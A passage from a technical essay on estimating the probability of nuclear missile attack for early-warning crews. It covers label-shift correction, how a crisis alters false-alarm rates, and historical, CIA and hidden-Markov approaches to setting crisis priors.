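Online methods update the estimate after each event, without storing a batch. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) dates the first of them to 2021. In its own online method, each new reading moves the estimated shares a little, by an amount that depends on a constant the developer chooses. Larger steps follow a change faster but leave a larger error. Hu and Barria measured the distance between estimated and true shares by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. In one test with 100 kinds of photograph, it was 0.190 for EM, 0.108 for their online method and 0.079 for their batch method. Classification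 accuracy was almost the same for all three, at 63.1 to 63.4 percent.

### Three hundred events without an attack

Suppose that a crisis has lasted 30 days, with ten events a day that could conceivably have been attacks, and that none of the 300 was. Suppose also that the crew identified every event correctly, which is the best case for these methods. If a share p of such events were attacks, the probability of seeing none in 300 would be (1 − p) to the power 300. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so the data give a 95 percent upper bound of about 1 percent on the share of attacks.

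This bound rules out almost no plausible prior. A run of 300 harmless events is nearly certain if the true prior is one in a million, and still has a 22 percent chance if it is one in two hundred. The quiet month therefore favours the lower prior by a factor of only 4.5, while the two priors differ by a factor of 5,000. For a detector output of 0.99, the lower prior gives a 0.01 percent probability of attack and the higher one gives 33 percent.

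It would take about 600 harmless events to rule out a base rate of one in 200, and three million to rule out anything above one in a million. At the rate Buckley detects launches, three million would take 200 to 700 years.

A real detector also makes mistakes, which confusion-matrix inversion has to subtract. Suppose it flags 99 percent of attacks and 1 percent of harmless events. The estimated share of attacks is then

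(share of events flagged − 0.01) / 0.98

If the true false-positive rate is 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent, the estimated base rate will be too high by 0.2 percentage points, or about one in five hundred. That is 2,000 times a prior of one in a million. Testers who measured the false-positive rate on 2,500 harmless events would typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points. Reducing the typical error to one in a million would take about ten billion harmless events.

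Chance variation in the crisis data is an even larger problem. Among 300 harmless events, the detector should flag three on average. It will flag six or more about one time in twelve, and the estimated share of attacks will then be at least 1 percent. It will flag two or fewer about 42 percent of the time, and the estimate will then be negative.

Sipka and colleagues advise against estimating the prior when there are extremely few samples. This advice is consistent with the theory. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that these estimators are known to approach the true ratios as the labelled and unlabelled samples both grow, but the relevant sample for attacks is empty.

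Some methods avoid an estimate of zero by adding an assumption about which class shares are likely. A common choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which in effect adds imaginary events to each class. Sipka and colleagues' experiments used the equivalent of two extra events per class. With 300 harmless events and two classes, this gives an attack prior of 2/304, or 0.66 percent, and a 0.99 output becomes a 40 percent probability of attack. Adding a thousandth of an event per class instead would lower that probability to 0.03 percent. The crisis data are identical in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the developer's assumption. Hu and Barria adjust this assumption automatically, but from the same readings, which contain no further information about attacks.

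### Why a larger batch would not help

All of these methods estimate how common a class is in a batch of past events. This is the right quantity in the pneumonia example, because the January batch contains sick patients and the next patient will come from the same population. But no batch contains a nuclear attack until the first one begins, so until then even a perfect estimator with unlimited data would correctly return zero.

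The crew needs to know the probability that the next event will be the first attack. That depends on decisions the adversary's leaders may not have made yet. Past launches would help estimate this probability only if the next event were a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones, and a crisis is a reason to think that it is not.

The error grows with each day of a crisis that passes without an attack. At ten harmless events a day, the upper bound on the share of events that are attacks falls from 26 percent after one day to 4 percent after a week and 1 percent after a month. It falls at the same rate whether the two governments are negotiating a settlement or moving their leaders into bunkers. An automatic system that used the estimate as its prior would therefore discount evidence of a real attack most heavily after a long and worsening confrontation.

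Including the current alarm in the batch creates a different problem, because its reading helps to set the prior that is then used to correct it. The table shows the results of applying EM to an alarm together with earlier events that each scored 0.01, for a detector with a training prior of one half.

| Alarm output | Earlier quiet events in the batch | Prior estimated by EM | Probability of attack with that prior | Probability of attack with a prior of one in a million |
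|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1% | 50% | 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 300 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| 0.9999 | 300 | 0.3% | 97% | 1% |

The first three rows describe the same alarm, but its probability of being an attack ranges from one to zero depending only on how many earlier events the engineers chose to include. With 99 or more quiet events, EM treats a single 0.99 reading as a false alarm and estimates a prior of zero. In the last row, the alarm is strong enough that EM counts it as an attack and estimates a prior of about one in 300, which then appears to confirm the alarm.

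Leaving the alarm out of the batch does not solve this. The 300 quiet events alone give an attack prior of zero, and the correction formula multiplies by the prior, so no later evidence could raise the probability above zero. The incremental method has the same weakness. If its first group of confidently classified events contains no attacks, its attack prior starts at zero and it cannot classify any of the remaining events as an attack.

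### Tracking the harmless events

The methods work much better for classes that occur often. In the earlier five-class example, a suspension of missile tests more than doubled the probability that an alarm was a massive attack. A detector's own data can reveal such a suspension quickly. The example assumed 300 tests a year, or about six a week, so a week without any would happen by chance only 0.3 percent of the time.

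To use the methods this way, analysts would leave the two hostile classes out of the estimation and set their rates from outside sources. They would then estimate the rates of the three harmless classes from recent readings and put all five rates into the correction formula. Lipton and colleagues similarly suggest merging classes that are too rare to estimate, so that the method can still estimate the others accurately. If the crew later establishes what each event was, counting the confirmed events is simpler and more reliable than any of these methods.

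Analysts would also have to choose how far back to look. Lipton and colleagues point out that a longer period reduces the error but makes the estimate less up to date. They recommend first testing whether the mix of events has changed, since a needless correction can make a good detector worse. Their test compares the detector's recent outputs with its outputs on held-out training data. If the difference is too large to be chance, something has changed, but the test alone can't show whether it was the mix of events or the signals themselves.

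Serious false alarms are too rare to track like this, even though their rate affects the probability of attack as much as the attack rate does. At two a year, the chance of a month without one is 85 percent. At eight a year, roughly the crisis rate implied by Wallace and colleagues' estimate, the chance is still about 50 percent. After a quiet month, a crew would have little idea which rate applied.

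## When a crisis changes the signals as well as the base rate

The correction formula and the estimation methods both assume label shift. Write P for probabilities in the training data and Q for probabilities in the crisis. Label shift means that for every class y and every sensor reading x,

Q(x|y) = P(x|y)

Recalibrating for a new base rate assumes that only the share of each class changes, while the signals each class produces stay the same. According to *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2022), this assumption is appropriate when the class causes the signals. An attack does cause the heat and radar echoes that sensors detect. But a crisis can change what harmless events look like, and a real attack may not look like the simulated ones.

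Tasche extends the correction formula to cover such changes. For each class i, let h(i) be how many times more often that class produces the present reading in the crisis than it did in training. Then, with s, q and r again standing for the detector's output, the training prior and the new prior,

corrected output for class i = [h(i) × s(i) × r(i)/q(i)] / [sum over all classes j of h(j) × s(j) × r(j)/q(j)]

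Under label shift, every h equals 1. Otherwise, with two classes, the odds from the base-rate correction must also be multiplied by h(attack)/h(no attack). Neither h value can be determined from the detector's output.

### Harmless events that look more like attacks

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *Iran targeted 7 Arab countries with 6,413 missiles, drones* (Anews, 2026) gives the Turkish news agency Anadolu's tally of Iranian fire at Arab states over the following 41 days. The United Arab Emirates and Kuwait alone reported intercepting 891 ballistic missiles, or about 22 a day. Crews at Buckley process 12 to 40 launches on an uneventful day, so these missiles would have raised their workload by about 55 to 180 percent. General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, said that US satellites detected Iran's launches (quoted in Combs, *No one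 can hear you screen*, 2026).

More launches of a familiar kind change only the base rate. The signals from harmless events change when more of those events resemble an attack, such as conventional missiles flying at a military base, or when the sensors work less well. Whiting also described persistent jamming of satellite communications and GPS. *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by August he was saying key radars had been hit during the war. Losing a radar leaves a crew with one fewer way to check satellite data.

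Warning procedures can also change in a crisis. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction, as Hayes describes it, treats warning of regional missiles differently from warning of an attack on North America. Regional missiles arrive so soon that commanders prefer a fast report to a certain one and accept more false reports. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release such a report, but in a crisis the site commander may reduce this to one. The same satellites serve both kinds of warning, and the instruction lists miscategorizing a missile as a known type of error.

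Suppose that in an ordinary year a warning system records 5,000 routine launches and 50 large missile exercises. One routine launch in 5,000 and one exercise in 50 produce a reading that looks like an attack, so there are two serious false alarms a year. In the crisis, the adversary holds 950 exercises a year, while routine launches stay at 5,000. Harmless events become only 18 percent more common, but serious false alarms rise to 20 a year. With a 1 percent weekly risk of attack, or 0.52 a year, the rate form of Bayes' rule gave a 21 percent probability that an alarm was real at two false alarms a year. At 20 a year, the odds are 0.52/20, or 0.026, and the probability falls to 2.5 percent.

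If an analyst updated the attack risk and the number of harmless events but assumed that the same proportion of harmless events would look like attacks, they would put the probability of an attack at 18 percent. In this example, correcting only the base rate overstates the danger about sevenfold.

### Attacks that look less like the simulations

The error can also go the other way, because an adversary planning a real attack would try to make it hard to recognise. Suppose a detector outputs 0.99 for 99 percent of simulated attacks and 1 percent of harmless events, and 0.01 for all others. With a prior of one in twenty, an output of 0.01 means a 0.05 percent probability of attack. If half of real attacks would get that low output, the true probability is 2.6 percent, about 50 times higher. A high output would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because its likelihood ratio would fall from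 99 to 50.

An attacker might instead begin by disabling the sensors. In *Space combat was 'critical to mission success' in US war in Iran* (2026), General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, says current threats include ground-based lasers and microwave weapons that can damage satellites. The loss of a satellite is then evidence of a possible attack, and some warning rules treat it that way. The table uses invented rates and a 1 percent weekly risk of attack.

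| Situation | Share of attacks that begin with an outage | Harmless outages a year | Probability of attack, given an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks resemble the simulations | 1% | 12 | 0.04% |
| The adversary plans to blind satellites first | 50% | 12 | 2% |
| Same plan, but jamming and faults are more common | 50% | 60 | 0.4% |

If developers had simulated few attacks of this kind, correcting only the base rate would give the figure in the first row. That figure is too low by a factor of 50 for the conditions in the second row and by a factor of ten for those in the third, where harmless outages have also become more common.

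### Missiles that can carry either warhead

Some missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, reports that China and Russia both deploy ground-launched ballistic missiles that can do this, or nuclear and conventional missiles that look alike. When the same missile can carry either warhead, its engine burns the same way with both, so the likelihood ratio between a nuclear and a conventional launch is about 1. Sensors then cannot distinguish the two, and the odds depend entirely on how often each kind of launch occurs.

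Suppose analysts put the risk of a nuclear launch with such a missile at 1 percent a week. If the adversary normally fires one conventional missile of that type a week, the odds that a given launch is nuclear are about 1 to 100. If it fires 20 a day and the weekly risk stays the same, the odds fall to 1 to 14,000. A nuclear missile fired in a conventional salvo would look like the others.

The rates have to come from intelligence about how the adversary arms its missiles, and Acton shows that this intelligence can be wrong in both directions. In 1962 the CIA judged all the Soviet cruise missiles it saw in Cuba to be conventional, although the Soviet Union had sent nuclear warheads for about eighty of them. During the same crisis, US leaders assumed, with little direct evidence, that two types of Soviet aircraft in Cuba were nuclear-armed. Acton is mainly concerned with such errors before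 a launch. He regards the danger of mistaking a conventional weapon for a nuclear one after launch as theoretical so far.

### Splitting the harmless class

In the exercise example, no kind of event changed its appearance. Routine launches still looked like attacks one time in 5,000, and exercises still did so one time in 50. The signals of the harmless class changed only because exercises made up a larger share of it. Label shift would therefore still hold for a detector with separate classes for routine launches and exercises, and the ordinary correction would give 2.5 percent.

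*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a related model in which the frequency of each class depends on a known circumstance, while the distribution of the remaining signals stays fixed for a given class and circumstance. For missile warning, the circumstance could be the launch area or the number of satellites in view. STRATCOM already records much of this. Operators must report any change in regional warning capability that they expect to last more than two minutes, and they rate a region as fully covered only if two satellites can see all of it.

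Every added class or circumstance needs its own base rate and error rate, which analysts have to estimate from fewer cases. Splitting events this way also fails if events within a class begin to look different, for example because jamming corrupts the data from routine launches.

### Re-estimating false alarms during the crisis

Crews could instead measure the new rate of serious false alarms directly. They would learn little from a quiet month, but a cluster of alarms can quickly show that the rate has risen. Three false alarms in 30 days are about 230 times more probable at 20 a year than at two a year. The new rate would still be very uncertain, because three alarms in a month are consistent with rates from about eight to 107 a year. With a 1 percent weekly risk of attack, the probability that the next alarm signals a real attack could be anywhere from 0.5 to 6.5 percent.

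Minor alarms are common enough for analysts to estimate their rate much better than that of serious ones. If minor alarms tripled, analysts might assume that serious ones had tripled too, but a crisis could easily affect the two differently. In the example, exercises caused half of the serious false alarms in peacetime and 95 percent of them in the crisis.

The estimate can also go out of date within weeks. The Anadolu tally in Anews, excluding Jordan, averages about 150 missiles and drones a day against the six Gulf states during the first 41 days of the war. *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that by mid-November the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council put the total at over 7,000. If the true figure was close to 7,000 and the two counts are comparable, the average since early April was only about four a day.

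Crews also need to establish what each event was. Anadolu counted 141 missiles and drones on the first day of the April ceasefire, but Iran denied launching anything at any country since the truce began. Sensors can confirm a missile launch while governments still dispute who was responsible.

### Models in which priors and signals change together

Factorizable joint shift is a model that allows both to change. It assumes that the ratio of new to old frequency, for each combination of reading x and class y, is the product of two factors:

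Q(x, y) / P(x, y) = g(x) × b(y)

Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, explains that this kind of shift amounts to two changes. First, the classes become more or less common, as in label shift. Then some readings become more or less common, while the probability of each class given a reading stays the same. A satellite failure that removes all readings from one region, whether they come from attacks or harmless events, would fit the second step.

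Under this model, every likelihood ratio changes by the same constant factor, so the correction only requires adding one more constant to the log-odds. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) makes the stricter assumption that each reading becomes more or less common by the same factor in every class. That factor cancels, so the ordinary correction remains exact. Neither model covers the surge in exercises, which made attack-like readings more common among harmless events only.

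Tasche proves that with two classes, under mild conditions, joint shift can fit the crisis readings perfectly with any attack share between 0 and 1, given a suitable constant. The readings therefore cannot determine the share. In an earlier example, where 20 of 100 events scored 0.9 and the other 80 scored 0.1, label shift gave a single answer of 12.5 percent attacks. Joint shift fits the same readings with one attack in a million if the likelihood ratio of a 0.9 output falls from 9 to 4.8, and with 50 percent attacks if the ratio rises to about 50.

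Tasche suggests two approaches. Analysts can take the class shares from an outside source and solve for the constant, or they can set the constant to 1, which assumes label shift again, and solve for the shares. Only the first is useful for estimating the probability of nuclear attack, and it still requires a crisis prior from an outside source.

### Tests for a broken assumption

Under label shift, the new readings must be a mixture of the distributions that each class had in training, as Lecestre (2025) explains in *Robust Label Shift Quantification*. If a detector flags 90 percent of attacks and 10 percent of harmless events, it will flag between 10 and 90 percent of any mixture of the two. If it flags 4 percent of a large batch, the label shift assumption has failed. With expectation maximisation, a mismatch between the predicted and observed readings signals this failure if it remains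 however long the procedure runs, according to Tasche's later paper.

The same detector might flag 20 percent of a batch because 12.5 percent of the events were attacks, or because the false-positive rate had doubled and there were no attacks. Both explanations fit, so the test would not detect a surge in attack-like exercises. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) states more generally that a change in the readings proves a change in the base rate only if the signals of each class have stayed fixed. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) notes that other researchers recommend such tests as a general way to detect change, even where label shift does not hold. The tests work better when the detector reports many separate measurements, because fewer combinations of measurements then look like a mixture of the old classes.

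Analysts who have chosen a correction in advance can test it as the crew identifies each event. The method in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) compares how well the corrected and uncorrected probabilities predict each outcome and adds up the evidence over time. A positive result confirms the direction of the change but not its size. The test could support a forecast that exercises will become more common, but it could not support a higher attack prior in time to be useful, because every event that turns out to be harmless is evidence against a higher prior.

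### Reporting a range

No correction determines the false-alarm rate precisely, so a warning system should show how much the probability of attack depends on it. The table gives that probability after a serious alarm, assuming the system would detect nearly any attack. The middle column uses the crisis rate implied by Wallace and colleagues' estimate.

| Risk of attack | 2 false alarms a year | 8 a year | 20 a year |
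|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a week | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 1% a week | 21% | 6% | 2.5% |
| 5% a week | 57% | 25% | 12% |

The 2.5 percent figure appears twice because a tenfold rise in the risk of attack and a tenfold rise in false alarms cancel out. An officer who saw only the probability for this particular alarm could not tell a fairly calm period from a dangerous one in which false alarms had become common, even though an attack within the week is ten times more likely in the dangerous period.

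## Where a crisis estimate of attack probability can come from

The calculations so far have used invented risks of attack, such as 1 percent a week. In a real crisis someone has to estimate the risk, and a detector's own data cannot provide that estimate. It could come from the historical record, the judgement of officials and forecasters, or models that combine intelligence reports.

### Historical frequencies and near misses

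No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a count of nuclear missile attacks gives a rate of zero. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) instead counts crises and mishaps that might have led to nuclear war. He concludes that the probability of a nuclear war over 66 years was more than 50 percent.

Lundgren starts with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at 1 percent. Lundgren weights the two estimates equally and gets 21.3 percent. He assumes that war would have required a major military provocation, such as a US invasion of Cuba, and that half of such provocations would have led to nuclear war. On these assumptions, the probability of a provocation was about 43 percent.

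Lundgren represents the probability of a provocation with a beta distribution, which works like a tally of imaginary past crises. He starts with 0.5 crises with a provocation and 0.672 without, which gives a probability of 0.5/1.172, or 43 percent. The Cuban missile crisis passed without a provocation, so he adds one to the second number. The probability of a provocation falls to 0.5/2.172, or 23 percent, and the probability of war falls to 11.5 percent. Counting all the other Cold War crises together as one more missile crisis lowers the probability of war to 7.5 percent per crisis.

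One peaceful crisis nearly halves the estimate because the imaginary tally contains barely more than one case. If Lundgren had given the same opinions the weight of ten imaginary crises, the probability of war would have fallen only from 21.3 to 19.4 percent. The historical record does not determine how much weight to choose.

Lundgren's estimate for mishaps depends even more on how he classifies a single event. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported an apparent launch of five US missiles as a false alarm. Petrov was right, but Lundgren counts the event as a mistake by the Soviet command, which had installed error-prone technology and procedures. Including this mistake, the only one in his data, raises his estimate of the probability that a mishap would cause a nuclear war during the Cold War from 14.6 to 34.9 percent. His combined estimate for crises and mishaps is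 44.3 percent over the 44 years of the Cold War, or about 1.3 percent a year.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, collected 60 historical incidents and sorted the routes to nuclear war into 14 scenarios, but declined to calculate a probability. Experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war, and Baum and his colleagues thought any figure would involve a lot of guesswork and probably be badly wrong. They also use baseball to show why a long-run average may not suit a particular year. Cleveland had won the World Series twice in 114 years, a rate of 1.8 percent a year, but oddsmakers gave the team a 17 percent chance in 2018 because it had good players. An analyst who raises the average risk of nuclear war to allow for a crisis cannot check the method against past results, as oddsmakers can with more than a century of baseball.

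### Judgements made during a crisis

Kennedy and Bundy had access to much the same intelligence, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 40. The table shows what their figures would have meant for a warning crew. It assumes that each crisis risk was spread evenly over 13 days, that there were two serious false alarms a year, and that any nuclear war would have begun with a Soviet missile attack that US sensors detected.

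| Source of the estimate | Risk of nuclear war | Probability that a serious alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| Lundgren, Cold War average | 1.3% a year | 0.65% |
| Bundy, 1962 | 1% in 13 days | 12% |
| Lundgren, for one missile crisis | 7.5% in 13 days | 52% |
| Kennedy, midpoint of his range | 41.7% in 13 days | 88% |

The peaceful outcome is only weak evidence about whether Bundy's or Kennedy's estimate was more accurate. That outcome had a 99 percent probability under Bundy's estimate and 58 percent under Kennedy's, so it favours Bundy's by a factor of only 1.7. Officials also face too few crises of this kind for anyone to establish whether their estimates are well calibrated.

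The last assumption behind the table is too strong, because a nuclear war could have started in other ways. The United States might have struck first, or a submarine crew might have fired a nuclear torpedo at sea. A warning crew needs only the probability that the adversary will launch missiles at the crew's country. If that kind of attack made up a tenth of the risk Kennedy had in mind, the last figure in the table would fall from 88 to 43 percent.

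Estimates from 2022, when US officials feared that Russia might use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine, are hard to use for the same reason. Bob Woodward's book *War* (2024) reports that the White House put the chance at 50 percent, up from 5 and then 10 percent. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in March 2024 that the CIA had put it at 50 percent or higher, but only if Ukrainian forces broke through Russian lines and threatened to retake Crimea. If that scenario had a one in five chance, it would add only about 10 percentage points to the overall risk. Both reports also concern nuclear use in Ukraine rather than a missile attack on the United States, which would have been much less likely.

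To be useful as a crisis prior, a forecast has to specify the attacker, the target, the type of attack and the period it covers. It should also include any conditions.

### The CIA's experiments with Bayes' rule

Around 1970 the CIA tested whether analysts could build up an estimate from individual intelligence reports. Zlotnick, who took part as an analyst, describes the test in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* (1972). The procedure used the odds form of Bayes' rule, R = P × L, where P is the odds before a report, L is the report's likelihood ratio and R is the revised odds. Analysts estimated only L. If they thought a troop deployment to a border was twice as likely before a war as otherwise, they entered 2/1. A computer multiplied this by the stored odds and kept the result for the next report.

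Analysts using the procedure don't have to defend their earlier conclusions, because they judge each report separately and the computer draws the conclusion. But the procedure still needs initial odds, and Zlotnick accepts that "there is no escaping some starting estimate of P".

He also found several difficulties with the likelihood ratios, all of which would affect an estimate of nuclear risk:

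- Evidence goes out of date. A Soviet assurance in the summer of 1962 that military aid to Cuba was defensive said less about Soviet policy with each month that passed.
- Some evidence influences the adversary's decision instead of resulting from it. Kennedy's public warnings against putting missiles in Cuba were more likely if missiles were coming, so an uncritical analyst would have raised the odds. Kennedy intended the warnings to lower them.
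- Reports can lose their value as a crisis grows. Once a large country has openly threatened a small one, troop movements fit a bluff almost as well as an invasion, and L falls to about 1.
- Analysts tend to disbelieve reports that conflict with what they already expect. Those who thought the Soviet Union would never send missiles to Cuba also doubted the refugees who said they had seen them.

The third difficulty matters most for warning, because mobilisation that would alarm an analyst in peacetime may add little to the estimate of attack probability late in a crisis, even if an attack is by then quite likely.

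The CIA (1974) later tried the method to estimate whether North Vietnam would launch a major offensive against the South. Beginning in late 1973, selected analysts submitted evidence and assigned likelihood ratios each week, and a parallel group drew on other intelligence agencies. Most participants spent half an hour to two hours a week on it. At first the calculated probabilities fell faster than the analysts' own estimates, which fell to similar levels a week or two later. Analysts who followed supplies and troop movements tended to give much higher estimates than those who followed politics.

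No major offensive took place before the weekly reports ended in June 1974, so the trial could not show whether the method would have given early warning. Zlotnick had foreseen that this would be a problem because the status quo continues in most weeks. *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, also published a comparison of the Bayesian and conventional methods for the Sino-Soviet border dispute. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence* covers three further studies and describes the one on the Middle East as the most complex and least satisfying.

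The CIA's critique of the Vietnam trial identified a more basic flaw in the data. Intelligence agencies report unusual events but not their absence, so the estimates did not change in quiet weeks. Suppose a certain kind of troop movement has a 60 percent chance of appearing in any week before an attack and a 30 percent chance otherwise. A week without it has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. Four such weeks should cut the odds of an attack to about a tenth of their earlier value, but a system that records only the movements will leave the odds too high.

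According to the critique, an estimate of the chance of attack before a fixed date, such as 30 June, becomes harder to interpret as the date approaches, so it would have been better to ask each week about the next 30 or 90 days. The critique also noted that in a fast-moving crisis, the analysts best able to assign likelihood ratios would be busy writing ordinary reports. The CIA was considering an interactive computer program to reduce this burden.

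### A model in which the crisis changes over time

Multiplying likelihood ratios works for a fixed hypothesis, but an adversary's plans can change during a crisis. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, use a hidden Markov model to allow for this. The crisis is always in one of several states, which the analyst cannot observe directly. At each step the model first allows for possible movement between states, then uses the latest signal to update the probability of each one:

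new probability of state x ∝ P(signal | x) × [sum over earlier states y of P(move from y to x) × old probability of y]

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be divided by their total.

An invented example shows how such a model could supply a crisis prior. An adversary is either preparing an attack or not, and the analyst starts with a 5 percent probability that it is. During preparation, the risk of attack is 2 percent each day. Dispersal of the adversary's mobile missiles is visible on 60 percent of days during preparation and 10 percent of other days. Each night, preparation has a 10 percent chance of stopping if it is under way and a 1 percent chance of starting if it is not. The last column again assumes two serious false alarms a year.

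| Time | Probability of preparation | Risk of attack per day | Probability that a serious alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 0.10% | 15% |
| After dispersal is seen | 24% | 0.48% | 47% |
| Next day, no dispersal seen | 11% | 0.23% | 29% |

In the model, the quiet day correctly counts as evidence against an attack. But the 2 percent daily risk is a judgement, and observing missile movements cannot test it.

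Blum and Paté-Cornell illustrate their model with the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. The hidden state is the position of the Japanese carrier fleet on a map of 276 triangles, updated every 12 hours. The fleet has one of six possible targets and may head there at once or after a delay. Blum and Paté-Cornell estimated the initial probabilities from documents US officials wrote at the time, then updated them for a breakdown in US-Japanese diplomacy on 24 November and a report that two Japanese task forces were forming.

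| Target | Initial probability | After the two reports |
|---|---|---|
| Manila Bay | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| Thailand | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| Kurile Islands | 14.5% | 0.1% |
| Oahu (Pearl Harbor) | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Borneo | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| Singapore and the Kra isthmus | 2.5% | 1.2% |

From 27 November, US listening stations heard nothing from the carriers. The Office of Naval Intelligence took this to mean they were in port. In the model, the probability of silence is 0.8 if the carriers are in home waters or on the open ocean, 0.5 if they are near a target, and 0.2 if they are near China or the Japanese-held Mandate islands, where US analysts expected a lot of radio traffic. Silence therefore did not distinguish a fleet in port from one crossing the Pacific, but it was evidence against a fleet close to Manila. As the silence continued, an immediate attack on Manila became less probable, because a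 fleet about to attack there should already have been close enough to hear. A delayed attack on Manila and an immediate attack on distant Oahu both became more probable.

The model also allows for faulty equipment by giving the two listening stations a 70 and a 90 percent chance of working reliably. If neither works, silence is not evidence. But given the fleet's position and which stations work, the model treats the silence in each 12-hour period as new evidence. A fleet under orders not to transmit will stay silent wherever it goes, so ten days of silence may provide little more evidence than one day.

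By 6 December, the day before the attack, the model put the probability of an attack on Oahu within seven days at only 2.5 percent. It still recommended an alert for Oahu as early as 2 December, when the probability was too low to see on the authors' graph. The authors had assumed that an attack on Oahu without warning would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert, a figure based only on their "sense of history". The date of the alert depends strongly on such assumptions, so it is not evidence that the model would have predicted the attack.

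The low probability for Oahu came mainly from the initial estimates. The model gave a 71 percent probability of an attack on Manila Bay by 11 December, but would have given 16 percent if all targets had started with equal probabilities. Blum and Paté-Cornell acknowledge that an analyst can never learn from the model that its inputs are wrong. Like US intelligence, they placed the carriers with certainty at Sasebo, in southern Japan, on 26 November, but the carriers had already gathered in the Kuriles, far to the north-east.

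### RYAN and the effect of collection rules

The Soviet KGB tried to measure the danger of nuclear attack. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, ordered officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike, in a programme called RYAN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". According to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a computer model supported the programme by comparing Soviet and US power, using about 40,000 weighted factors. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe if it had at least 60 percent of US power, but by 1984 the model's estimate of Soviet power had fallen to 45 percent. The model measured relative strength, and converting its results into a probability of attack would have required further assumptions.

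Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later published the programme's instructions with the historian Christopher Andrew. Officers had to watch for lights on late in government buildings, unusual numbers of official cars, and blood drives. Gordievsky and Andrew write that officers had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. This information alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more reports.

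This rule made the reports nearly worthless as evidence. If officers report every lit window, they will send almost as many reports in peacetime as before an attack, and the likelihood ratio of each report will be close to 1. Suppose headquarters receives 20 such reports and gives each a ratio of 1.5. The reports then multiply the odds of an attack by about 3,300, which raises a prior probability of one in 100,000 to 3 percent. If the true ratio is 1.05, they multiply the odds by only 2.7, and the probability stays below one in 30,000. Headquarters could make an error of this size without any deception by the West.

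The CIA analysts had no reports of events that failed to happen, and RYAN's officers had strong reasons to pass on meaningless observations. Both reporting biases raise an estimate. Analysts who build a model from indicators therefore need to know how often each indicator appears in ordinary times, and how often officers look for it and report finding nothing.

### Using a range of priors

None of these sources can justify a single precise prior. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* (1995), by Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, separates an officer's uncertainty about whether an attack is under way from analysts' uncertainty about which probabilities to use in working that out. The second kind is called epistemic uncertainty. Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck ask how to include it without breaking the rules of probability, and how much it should matter when an error could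 cause an accidental nuclear attack.

One approach is to give each plausible prior a weight. If m is the weighted average of the priors and L is the likelihood ratio of the evidence, then

probability of attack = (m × L) / (m × L + 1 − m)

Suppose analysts consider a prior of one in a million and a prior of one in twenty equally credible, and then receive an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 99. The priors average 2.5 percent, and updating that average gives a 72 percent probability of attack. Updating each prior separately gives 0.01 percent and 84 percent, which average only 42 percent. Averaging the priors first is correct because the alarm is also evidence about which prior is right. If the alarm sounds in 99 percent of real attacks and 1 percent of other cases, it is about six times more probable under the higher prior.

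The average depends almost entirely on the higher prior and its weight. If the analysts gave the one-in-twenty prior a weight of 10 percent instead of 50, the probability of attack would fall from 72 to 33 percent. Some forecasting groups combine estimates with a geometric mean, which for two figures is the square root of their product. Here it would give a prior of about one in 4,500, and the probability of attack would be 2 percent. A display that showed only the final probability would hide the analysts' choice of how to combine the priors, which does not depend on the sensor data.

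Analysts who cannot defend any set of weights can apply Bayes' rule to both ends of the range of priors. A higher prior always gives a higher posterior, so every prior in between gives a posterior between those two results. The table uses a range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Lowest probability of attack | Highest probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no useful evidence) | 0.001% | 5% |
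| 99 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 9,801 | 9% | 99.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 91% | 99.998% |

In every row, the odds at the top of the range are about 5,300 times those at the bottom. Evidence moves the whole range without changing this ratio. The range of probabilities looks widest in the middle rows and becomes narrow only when the evidence is overwhelming.

Uncertainty about the evidence widens the range further. If the likelihood ratio could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the probability of attack in this example could range from 0.01 to 98 percent. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that examining signals can increase uncertainty as well as reduce it, and that decision makers need to know about either change.

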